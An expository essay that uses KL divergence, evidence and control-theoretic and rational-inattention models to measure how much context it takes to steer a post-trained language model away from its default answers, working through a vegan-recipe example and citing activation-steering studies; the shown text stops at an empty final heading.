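# How much evidence it takes to steer a post-trained language model: information-theoretic measures and where they fail

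## Default behaviour, context and the units of information

In-context steering means changing how a language model answers by adding text to its input, without changing the model itself. A user steers the model by mentioning a diet before asking for a recipe, or by pasting in three old emails before asking for a fourth. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to answer in certain ways by default. A short remark is enough to change some of these defaults, while others persist through a long prompt. Researchers have tried to express this difference in units of information, using measures from control theory, economics and statistics. These measures capture different quantities, so the basic terms need exact definitions.

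### Probabilities and post-training

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer, so the model also defines a distribution over complete answers, and steering changes this distribution. When the answer must be Yes or No, an experimenter can read the distribution from the first token's probabilities. When the answer is free text, the experimenter has to collect written answers and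 grade them, often with a second model.

Pretraining sets these probabilities first, by having the model predict the next token across billions of tokens of web text. Post-training covers what comes after. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field grew around the method in that title. Three techniques recur in work on steering:

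- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a target response to each training prompt. Taken to its limit, it gives that response a probability of one.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements of which answer is better. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from.
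- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective but fits the language model straight to the preference data, with no separate reward model.

All of these make some answers more probable at the expense of others. That is their purpose, but the shift can be larger than the training data justifies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that a slight majority among the people who supply judgements can become a strong preference in the trained model.

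The *default distribution*, or baseline, is the set of probabilities a post-trained model gives to its possible answers when the context contains no steering material. A *confident* default puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and an *uncertain* default spreads it over several. The same model can be confident on one question and uncertain on another. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked six small models whether they would say statements typical of particular personality traits. Baselines differed widely between models and traits. On openness, Phi-3-mini's answers were almost all at one end of the scale.

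### What counts as steering

Steering text can be an instruction ("answer in Hindi"), a document for the model to work from, a set of worked examples (called demonstrations in the technical literature), or a description of a persona. Persona descriptions often go in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's words. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting of any sort leaves the model's weights unchanged. Only the context and the activity inside the network change.

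Prompting is a different operation from further training, even on the same text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a counting example in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on that list instead will not start its next text with 64, though it will continue the counting pattern once someone starts a sequence. In their notation, prompting gives P(X|C), the distribution of text X given a context C, whereas fine-tuning changes P(X) itself.

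Some uses of context are barely steering. Early users of pretrained models supplied examples mainly to draw out an ability the model already had, such as translation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from *in-context steerability*, where the model must use new information to override its prior expectations. Its example is writing an email in a particular user's style, which the model has to learn from samples or a detailed description because the question doesn't specify it. Dierking and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as the ability to enact a perspective when explicitly told to. Here the term covers both senses and means a model's ability to take up a behaviour or distribution other than its default when the context calls for it. Both groups found that post-training can weaken this ability.

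### The units, on a yes/no answer

Dierking and colleagues mention a vegan who asks an assistant for a recipe. The question is whether the recipe is free of animal products. Suppose, with invented figures, that the default gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" a probability of 0.9. The user wants "yes", so "yes" is the *target*.

An answer's *surprisal* is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The target has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, and "no" has only 0.11. The logarithm is used because the surprise of two independent events should be the sum of their separate surprises, which Ghahramani's *Information Theory* illustrates with a moose on Wall Street and a solar eclipse.

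*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all the answers, here 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.33 nats. With two possible answers, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when both are equally likely. Entropy describes the default as a whole and does not depend on what the user wants. For a user who is happy with butter and eggs, the entropy is the same 0.33 nats as for the vegan, but the target surprisal is 0.11 instead of 2.30.

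The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of ln(P/Q), taken under P. If a remark from the user raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence of the new distribution from the default is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order matters, since the divergence of a fifty-fifty answer from this default is 0.51 nats, while that of the default from fifty-fifty is 0.37. Steering toward "yes" can raise the divergence from the default to at most 2.30 nats, the surprisal of "yes" under the default, which it reaches when "yes" is certain.

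*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer, averaged over contexts. Suppose half of all users mention being vegan, and the model then answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The other half mention nothing, and the probability stays at 0.1. Across all users, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Given the user's message, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The difference, 0.37 nats when calculated from unrounded values, is the mutual information between message and answer. It would be zero if the model's answers did not depend on the remark. It also depends on the mix of users, so changing the share who mention being vegan changes it even if the model responds to each message exactly as before.

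The *log odds* of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the combined probability of all the alternatives. The target starts at a probability of 0.1, so its log odds start at ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, +2.20 at 0.9 and +4.60 at 0.99. Log odds have no upper limit, so they still reflect changes near certainty that barely alter the KL divergence.

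The last quantity, the *log-likelihood ratio*, describes the context. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a text is under one hypothesis than under another. If vegans are 1,000 times as likely as other users to write "Only suggest recipes without animal products", that sentence provides ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 nats of evidence that the writer is vegan.

Codebreakers added up evidence in this way during the Second World War. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper by Turing (typeset edition, 2015), works through the case of a man who may have died of heart failure. The starting odds that he did are 1 to 4. He died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Under Turing's made-up statistics, these facts are 8/3, 12/5 and 10 times more likely if the theory is true. They therefore provide 0.98, 0.88 and 2.30 nats of evidence,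 a total of 4.16. Subtracting 1.39 for the unfavourable starting odds leaves 2.77 nats, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour.

Turing set two conditions that also matter for prompts. The terms can be added only if the facts are independent of one another given the cause of death, and three sentences that repeat one point would not be independent. He also warned, about a different example, that comparing two theories leaves out others that nobody has yet proposed. Similarly, comparing only "vegan" and "not vegan" leaves out the user who is cooking for a vegan guest.

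### Shift, evidence and length

Three quantities compete for the name of "cost" when people discuss steering:

- The *shift* is the KL divergence of the steered output distribution from the default distribution. It describes what happened to the answers.
- The *evidence* is the log-likelihood ratio of the context, and so describes how strongly the text favours one hypothesis over another.
- The *length* is the number of tokens or examples the user supplies, which is the part the user notices.

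The recipe request shows that a longer context can carry less evidence. One user pastes in a page of eight favourite recipes, all for dishes such as vegetable soup and pasta with tomato sauce. A vegan's favourites would all be free of animal products, but suppose that, for dishes this ordinary, 80% of other people's favourites would be too. Each recipe then multiplies the odds by only 1.25, which is 0.22 nats. Another user writes the six-word instruction about animal products, worth 6.91 nats. A third writes the same instruction and adds "I have been vegan for ten years", which we can suppose multiplies the odds by a further hundred. If the evidence adds directly to the log odds of the answer, as in a Bayesian account, the figures are as follows.

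| Context | Length | Evidence (nats) | Probability of the target | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering material | 0 words | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Eight favourite recipes | about 400 words | 1.79 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Six-word instruction | 6 words | 6.91 | 0.99 | 2.23 |
| Instruction and added sentence | 13 words | 11.51 | 0.9999 | 2.30 |

The page of recipes is more than sixty times as long as the instruction but shifts the output only about a seventh as far. The added sentence provides 4.6 nats of evidence but only 0.07 nats of shift, because the shift was already close to its maximum. Instructions are not always more effective than examples. For the email in the user's own style, "write it the way I do" is also six words long but gives almost no information about the style, whereas three old emails give a good deal.

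Experiments on real models show similar gaps, though each used its own measure of effect. Miehling and colleagues deliberately separated the baseline, the number of steering statements and the resulting change. Their index compares the steered answers with the baseline, on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the two extremes of a trait. Averaged over traits, one statement moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.22 toward the positive end and 0.56 toward the negative end, and Granite-7B-lab by 0.05 and 0.16. The effect of a single statement therefore varied widely with the model and the direction. The effect also levelled off after fewer statements in the more advanced models, which the researchers think is probably because the later statements were redundant.

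Askell and colleagues tried a much longer context, a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. People seemed to prefer the resulting answers only slightly over those from a one-conversation prompt. Human preference is a different measure, and it cannot be converted into nats of shift. The researchers also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always present, by minimising the KL divergence between the prompted model and the model in training. Before the first training step, these are the same model with and without the prompt, so the initial loss is the shift the prompt produces, measured on a large body of text.

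The *exchange rate* between length and evidence is the amount of evidence a model extracts from one more example or token, and it need not be constant. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples of a persona's answers and read the probabilities of Yes and No directly. Their results fit well with a curve in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so a late example added less evidence than an early one.

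Two of the figures in the recipe example can be calculated before the user writes anything, because they depend only on the default distribution. The target's surprisal of 2.30 nats caps the shift, and its log odds of −2.20 mean that 2.20 nats of evidence would bring the answer to even chances. Neither figure gives the number of words needed. At 0.22 nats each, the user would need ten ordinary recipes to reach even chances, but a single tofu scramble would be enough if only one in twenty other users would list such a dish, since ln 20 is 3.00. The 2.20-nat figure itself holds only if a real model's log odds move by the evidence in its context, and if post-training has not changed how far each nat moves them. It remains open whether shift, evidence or length can measure how much context steering takes, and whether the default distribution is enough to calculate that amount in advance.

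## The control view: the cost of steering is divergence from the default

The control view treats the shift, the KL divergence of the steered answers from the default ones, as the penalty for steering. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of moving a system toward a goal with as little effort as possible. Control theorists call what a system does when left alone its passive behaviour. Examples are a boat drifting, a robot arm moving with its motors off, and a language model answering with no steering text in its context. A controller receives a reward for good outcomes and a penalty for each departure from passive behaviour. The case for this view is strong because a few simple assumptions lead to exact formulas for the best steered distribution and its penalty.

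### Paying for changed probabilities

In most control problems, the controller chooses from a set of actions, such as "go left" and "go right", each of which determines the probabilities of the next state. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov instead lets the controller rescale the passive probabilities, which are those that apply without control, in any way that keeps their sum at one. The cost is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the passive ones.

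Todorov interprets this cost as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price on each possible next state, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects that amount if the price is negative. In the recipe example, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9 gives "yes" a price of 2.20 nats and "no" a price of −2.20. The controller pays 2.20 nats with probability 0.9 and collects 2.20 with probability 0.1, so the expected payment is the 1.76 nats of divergence calculated earlier.

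A controller penalized for diverging from the default rarely forces an outcome. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin for which heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. The best policy lowers the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for making tails certain.

The controller cannot produce an outcome that has a passive probability of zero, because the divergence would be infinite. This restriction hardly matters for language models, because the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026, *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*). Steering a model to any given answer therefore requires a finite divergence, although it may be enormous.

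*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the same cost to whole trajectories, the sequences of states that a system passes through. For a language model, a trajectory is a complete answer and each token is a step. Path integral control, which Kappen published in 2005, is a special case in which a system moves continuously under random noise and a controller pushes it at every moment. The KL divergence then equals the squared push, a measure of physical effort, divided by twice the variance of the noise and added up over time. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) proves a similar identity for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

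In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive the same cost from general assumptions. They treat a decision as a change from prior to final behaviour. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that rarer events cost more, and that the costs of successive changes add up. Only a cost proportional to the event's surprisal, −ln p, meets these conditions.

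They illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box. A piston confines the molecule to a fraction p of the volume, and at constant temperature the work needed is proportional to −ln p. Turning a coin heads up and turning a train to face north fix the same amount of information if the two outcomes were equally probable beforehand. But the train takes far more energy per nat, so each device has its own conversion factor between information and work.

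Costs other than KL also give a workable theory. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the framework to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. The argument for KL in particular depends on requiring the costs of successive changes to be additive.

### The best distribution for a given reward

Write p₀(y) for the default probability of an answer y, r(y) for its reward, and λ for the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward. The controller looks for the distribution p that maximises

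Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)].

The solution is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the exponential tilt of the default. To prove that it is the best choice, rearrange it to r(y) = λ ln [p*(y)/p₀(y)] + λ ln Z and substitute this for the reward in the first expression. The default probabilities cancel, leaving

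λ ln Z − λ KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. The value at the optimum is λ ln Z, which is the expected reward under p* minus the penalty for diverging from the default.

Suppose the vegan's target recipe earns a reward of 1 and any other recipe earns 0. The best steering raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.23 with λ = 1, to 0.86 with λ = 0.25, and to 0.9996 with λ = 0.1. As λ, the penalty on divergence, falls to zero, the controller picks the answer with the highest reward, and as λ grows without limit, it leaves the default unchanged. Ortega and Braun use the inverse, β = 1/λ, and interpret it as the resources available to a decision-maker.

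The tilt preserves the relative probabilities of responses that have the same reward. If the default offers lentil soup twice as often as tomato pasta and both are vegan, lentil soup remains twice as probable after steering. This is much of why KL divergence is an appealing way to measure steering, since a user who asks for a vegan recipe usually wants everything else about the answer to stay the same.

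RLHF uses the same formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents RLHF as KL-regularised control, with the model before this training as the reference. The KL penalty keeps the trained model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Training adds the difference in reward between two answers, divided by λ, to their log odds. When a user steers the finished model, that model's default becomes the passive behaviour, and the reward represents what that user wants.

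### The least divergence that reaches a target

Most users have a particular answer in mind, not a reward function, and want to get it with some reliability. The useful measure is therefore the smallest divergence that raises the answer's probability from its default value p to a desired value q.

Many distributions give the target a probability of q. The divergence of any of them from the default has three parts: the divergence between the two-way splits "target or not", q times the divergence within the target set, and (1 − q) times the divergence among the other answers. The last two parts are zero if the steering keeps the relative proportions on each side, as the exponential tilt does. The minimum is therefore

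q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Raising a target's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 requires a divergence of 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or 3.82 nats. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 requires 0.9 × ln 2.25 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or 0.55 nats, about one-seventh as much.

| Default probability of the target | Nats to reach 0.5 | Nats to reach 0.9 | Nats to reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
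| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

The last column is the target's surprisal. As q approaches 1, the second term of the formula vanishes and the first becomes ln(1/p). This agrees with the molecule in the box, where confining the molecule for certain to a fraction p of the volume also takes −ln p.

### From tokens to whole answers

The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text that the steered model writes.

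Suppose a model answers an English question in Hindi once in 1,000 times. Making it always answer in Hindi requires a divergence of 6.9 nats from the default, nearly all of it at the first word. Once an answer has opened in Hindi, the default model would continue in Hindi anyway, so the later tokens add almost nothing. Now suppose a user wants a 200-token answer without a certain common word, and the default model gives this word a probability of 0.05 at every position. Excluding it adds −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, per token. The total is 10.3 nats, more than for changing the language, although few readers would notice the difference.

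The best correction at each token depends on the rest of the answer. Cohen and colleagues derive it from the exponential tilt. For each candidate token, they average exp(reward/λ) over the default model's continuations from that token, then add the logarithm of that average to the token's score. A token that is harmless in itself can therefore receive a large correction if it tends to lead to poor answers.

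### Why surprisal sets the price and entropy does not

The default enters the minimum-divergence formula only through p, the probability it gives the target. How the model divides the rest of its probability makes no difference, so the minimum divergence depends on the target's surprisal and not on the default's entropy.

A default that puts 99% on one answer and 1% on a rival has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, and making the rival certain requires a divergence of 4.6 nats from that default. A default that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats, and making any one of them certain requires a divergence of 6.9 nats, more than the first default required.

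When there are only two possible answers, a model with lower entropy is always harder to steer towards the less likely one, because any probability the favourite gains comes from its rival. Path integral control is similar. A push of a given size diverges less from the default when the noise is larger, because a wider spread makes distant outcomes less surprising. With many separate answers, higher entropy doesn't always make steering easier, because spreading the probability more widely can leave less for the answer the user wants.

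The divergence required depends just as much on how narrow the request is. If the 1,000 equally likely answers are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, steering the model to any even number requires 0.69 nats, a tenth of what steering it to 417 requires. If the default already gives one answer 99% probability, steering the model to that answer requires 0.01 nats.

Entropy gives the average shift needed to make an answer certain if users want each answer exactly as often as the default produces it. But people who steer a model mostly want answers it seldom gives, so they need a larger shift on average. The control view therefore makes the testable prediction that two questions need the same minimum shift if the default gives their target answers the same probability, however confident the model is about its other answers. It does not predict that steering them takes the same number of words.

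### Divergence as a budget

Researchers already use KL divergence to limit steering, mainly in activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Some methods limit the vector itself. For example, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) penalises the vector's squared length. But two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the answers.

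*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the control objective and its tilted solution. Its method adds a vector to the last internal state before the model computes its token scores, and adjusts the vectors for each prompt to raise the score from a reward model. These vectors cannot in general produce the ideal tilted distribution, so the method looks for a close approximation. It estimates the divergence caused by a small vector as half the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the default probabilities. A vector that raises every token's score equally causes no divergence, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

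On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, this penalty kept the divergence to 47.5 nats per answer, compared with 162.2 for steering without a penalty and 303.9 for AISP, a competing method. The penalised method also achieved slightly higher reward than either. The unpenalised vectors were only 1.4 times as long as the penalised ones but caused 3.4 times the divergence, so length was a poor guide to divergence. Entesari and colleagues measured these divergences along text written by the default model. The control cost requires the divergence along the steered model's own text, which could be different.

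Other experiments hold KL constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best one for steering. They adjusted each intervention to cause the same divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction could do better merely by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, in three models, steering along the best detecting direction moved the margin between true and false answers only 21–64% as far as steering along a simpler one, the difference between the average activations for true and for false answers.

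The same dose also had much larger effects on some questions than on others. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward admitting ignorance, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models had wavered between wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer. The budget limited divergence on unrelated text, though, so divergence on the questions themselves may have differed between the two groups.

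*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) also matches the dose on neutral prompts, at a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. Its test case is a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. This direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23, while 95% of random directions at the same dose moved it by less than 2.35. A KL budget holds the overall disturbance constant, but the direction determines how much of it goes toward the intended change.

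Both of these studies average over the default distribution, whereas the control cost averages over the steered one. The two figures are nearly equal for small shifts but differ for large ones. Raising the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question from 0.01 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 3.82 nats in the control order and 2.22 in the reverse order. Making "yes" certain gives 4.61 nats in the control order, but the reverse divergence is infinite because the steered model never answers "no", which the default sometimes does. A budget in nats therefore means little without the order of the divergence and the text used to measure it.

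### The user can only choose words

None of these methods adds anything to the context. The closest practical counterpart to the theory's controller is logit bias, a setting in some commercial interfaces that adds a fixed amount to the score of each token the user selects. It takes up no context and acts directly on the output probabilities, but it is still limited. Cohen and colleagues show that a single fixed set of biases matches the ideal tilt if the ideal correction is the same for every prompt and at every point in the answer, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

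A user with a text box has even less control, which is the main objection to treating divergence as the cost of steering. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) lists the theory's two key assumptions, that the controller can change the distribution of the next state as desired and that the cost of control is the KL divergence. Neither holds for someone writing a prompt. The user can only choose among texts, and the model computes a distribution from each. The divergence measures the resulting shift, not the user's effort. If one person types "vegan" and another writes a page about their diet, and both raise the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the shift is 1.76 nats in both cases.

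Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested how freely a prompt can set a model's next-token probabilities. In four models, including GPT-2 and Llama3-8B, they used automated search to find prompts that came as close as possible to chosen target distributions. Distributions of very low or very high entropy were easier to reach than those in between. "Soft" prompts, which are vectors that need not correspond to any token, generally came closer than prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts matched low-entropy targets almost perfectly. A distribution that puts nearly all the probability on one randomly chosen token is very far from most defaults in KL divergence, so a large divergence does not by itself make a distribution hard to reach.

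A small KL budget for an activation vector is not evidence that a short prompt could have the same effect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can reproduce the steered activations. The theorem concerns internal states, so a prompt might still produce similar answers.

Defenders of the control view can reply that the theory allows different conversion factors between information and effort, as with Ortega and Braun's molecule and train. A prompt could have its own factor, in words per nat, and the divergence would still give the number of nats. This reply works only if the factor is reasonably stable. In the example of the two diets, it is several hundred times larger for one user than for another who wants the same thing from the same model.

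Todorov offers a more technical way to bring back a menu of actions with their own costs. The method solves for passive probabilities and state costs that reproduce each action's total cost. It then finds the best unrestricted controller and replaces its choice with the nearest action on the menu. In a problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine, the resulting policy was only 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. The same method could perhaps be applied to a list of prompts and the effort each requires, but someone would have to measure that effort first. The passive probabilities would then be chosen to fit the measured costs and would no longer be the model's default distribution, so the cost of a prompt could not be calculated from the default alone.

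## The rational inattention view: reading the context is itself costly

The control view penalizes changing the answers, as if whoever changes them already knew which ones the user wanted. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, penalizes the effort of finding out. For example, shoppers rarely compare the price of every loaf in a supermarket, because comparing takes effort. The theory assumes that people choose how much to learn and stop when learning more isn't worth the effort. Applied to steering, it suggests that a prompt with strong evidence can still fail because reading it closely wasn't worth the effort.

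### The price of a nat of attention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that actions depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity, which caps the mutual information between the two. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, replace the cap with a constant loss of utility per unit of information, so a decision maker can acquire more information when more is at stake. They motivate the use of mutual information with the example of someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which reduces utility by the same amount. The mutual information is then proportional to the expected number of questions.

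Suppose that context c occurs with frequency μ(c), and that a reader responds to it with answer a with probability P(a|c), earning a payoff u(a,c). Let P̄(a) be the average probability of a over all contexts, and κ the price of one nat in units of payoff. The reader maximises

Σ μ(c) P(a|c) u(a,c) − κ Σ μ(c) KL(P(·|c) ‖ P̄).

The first sum is the expected payoff, and the second is the mutual information between context and answer. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy is

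P(a|c) = P̄(a) exp(u(a,c)/κ) / Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reader has no reason to prefer any answer before reading, P̄ is the same for all of them, and the rule becomes the logit formula that economists often fit to consumer choices.

This is the exponential tilt from the control view, except that the reference distribution is the reader's average behaviour, P̄, rather than the default that KL control fixes before steering begins. P̄ therefore appears on the right side of the formula and is also the average of the left side over contexts. It usually has no closed form, but it can be computed by guessing P̄, tilting it for each context, averaging the results and repeating.

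Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, describes the average as the centre of the reader's behaviour, meaning that no other single reference gives a smaller average KL divergence. In the earlier example, half of all users raise the probability of a vegan recipe from 0.1 to 0.9 by mentioning their diet. The average divergence is 0.88 nats from the default but 0.37 nats from the average behaviour. If only one user in a hundred is vegan, the average probability falls to 0.108, and the divergence for a vegan's request rises from 0.37 to 1.69 nats, even though the request has the same effect on the answer.

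### Who is paying attention?

One way to apply the theory is to treat the language model as the inattentive reader. The payoff would be the reward training gave an answer in a particular context, and μ would be the mix of contexts in training. P̄ would be the model's average answers over that mix. P̄ therefore differs from the default distribution, which covers only contexts with no steering material.

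The penalty κ is harder to interpret. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does as much calculation on an irrelevant sentence as on a relevant one of the same length, so ignoring a sentence saves no calculation. The penalty might instead come from training, if a network of limited size can learn only so many ways for its answers to depend on context. It might also come from the reasoning that some models write out before answering, since they can write more or less of it for a given prompt. Neither possibility gives a value for κ.

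The user is a more natural candidate, since people do economise on effort. The unknown state is then how a particular model will interpret a message, and the action is the message the user sends. P̄ describes the user's habitual prompts, and κ is the time and money it takes to learn one nat about the model. κ may differ between sources of information. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, set it separately for each source, noting that a car buyer can see the price more easily than the condition of the car. Similarly, a user can read a model's answer quickly but may need an hour to check it.

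Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, tested a version of this with a program as the sender. Five open-weight models read the same questions and picked the description that matched the task, with error rates from 1.7% to 10.7%. Before sending a question, the program could make one test query to identify the model, and it did so only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

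It made a query in 18% of cases, which lowered the error rate from 3.84% to 3.79%. Knowing the model's identity for certain would have lowered it only to 3.77%. Querying every time raised the share of correctly identified models from 25% to 44%, but the error rate was still 3.80%, because the extra information rarely changed which message was best. In a separate experiment, rewriting the questions cut errors from 4.16% to 2.31%, mostly by stating what kind of output was wanted, and this helped all five models. Information about which model was reading therefore helped little in this setting. These figures also leave out the effort of writing, so they do not measure the full burden of a longer prompt.

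### When evidence goes unread

The theory's most distinctive prediction appears in a case with two states and two answers. Suppose the user is either vegan or not, and the reader must choose between a vegan recipe and an ordinary one. The reader earns 1 if the recipe matches the user and 0 otherwise. Before reading the context, the reader assigns probability μ to the user not being vegan.

After reading, the reader assigns probability γ to the user not being vegan. The best guess then earns the larger of γ and 1 − γ, and the reader saves κ times the entropy of γ for the uncertainty left unresolved. Plotted against γ, the sum of these two terms has two equal peaks, where the log odds are +1/κ and −1/κ. New beliefs must average out to the old one, so a reader who starts between the peaks can gain by learning just enough to end up at one peak or the other. Outside the peaks, the curve bends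 downwards, so any spread of beliefs around the starting point gives a lower average, and the reader does best to learn nothing.

The reader thus acquires information only if

1/(1 + e^(1/κ)) < μ < e^(1/κ)/(1 + e^(1/κ)),

or, equivalently, if the prior log odds are between −1/κ and 1/κ. At κ = 0.5 the limits are about 0.12 and 0.88. The table compares this reader with a Bayesian who reads for free and finds the six-word instruction from the earlier example, worth 6.91 nats.

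| Prior probability that the user is not vegan | Information acquired at κ = 0.5 (nats) | Chance that the inattentive reader gives a vegan user a vegan recipe | Bayesian's belief that the user is vegan after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.996 |
| 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.994 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.991 |

Enough evidence can overcome any Bayesian prior short of certainty. An inattentive reader whose confidence is above the upper limit decides to ignore the message before reading it, so the strength of its evidence makes no difference. Repeating the instruction would not help, but higher stakes or a lower reading cost would. Doubling the payoff raises the limit from 0.88 to 0.98. With the original payoff, a reader who is 90% sure starts reading once the cost per nat falls below 0.455.

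A language model processes every token anyway, so training would have to settle in advance which contexts it ignores. The theory then makes a testable prediction, because κ determines both the threshold for ignoring the context and the reader's accuracy when it starts at even odds, and the two are equal (0.88 here). If a model follows a plain instruction 99% of the time on questions where it has no leaning, it should ignore such instructions only when it is more than 99% confident in its default answer, given equal stakes. Experiments discussed later, in which one document contradicts a fact the model is sure of, directly test whether there is a confidence level above which the model ignores the context.

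### Answers that drop out of consideration

With more than two options, a reader may ignore some of them altogether. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that rational inattention leads people to choose from only a subset of the available options, called a *consideration set*. In simple settings, this set contains the options that are best on their own merits, but in richer ones, whether an option is included depends on all the alternatives.

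Matějka and McKay give an example in which a traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is always worth 0.5. Each bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal chances, so all three have the same expected payoff. If the speeds of the two buses have a correlation of −0.4, both are slow 15% of the time, and in those cases the train is the best choice. But if each nat of information the traveller acquires reduces the payoff by 0.4, their formula implies that the traveller never takes the train, because finding out which bus is faster is more worthwhile than checking whether both are slow.

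If an answer's average probability is zero, the tilt keeps it at zero in every context. A language model's probabilities never quite reach zero, so the closest equivalent would be an answer that stays extremely rare even in contexts where it is clearly appropriate. In the control view, a rare answer needs a large shift because of its own surprisal, whereas in the rational inattention view, an answer can be missing because, given the other answers available, detecting the contexts where it is appropriate isn't worthwhile.

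Adding an option can also lead someone to choose an existing option they had never chosen before. Suppose someone ignores the evidence and always takes a safe option. Adding a risky option with high stakes can make the evidence worth reading, and the evidence may then favour a third option that was already available. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports this effect in people. The effect rules out explanations in which attention stays fixed and choices are merely noisy.

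### Is mutual information the right cost?

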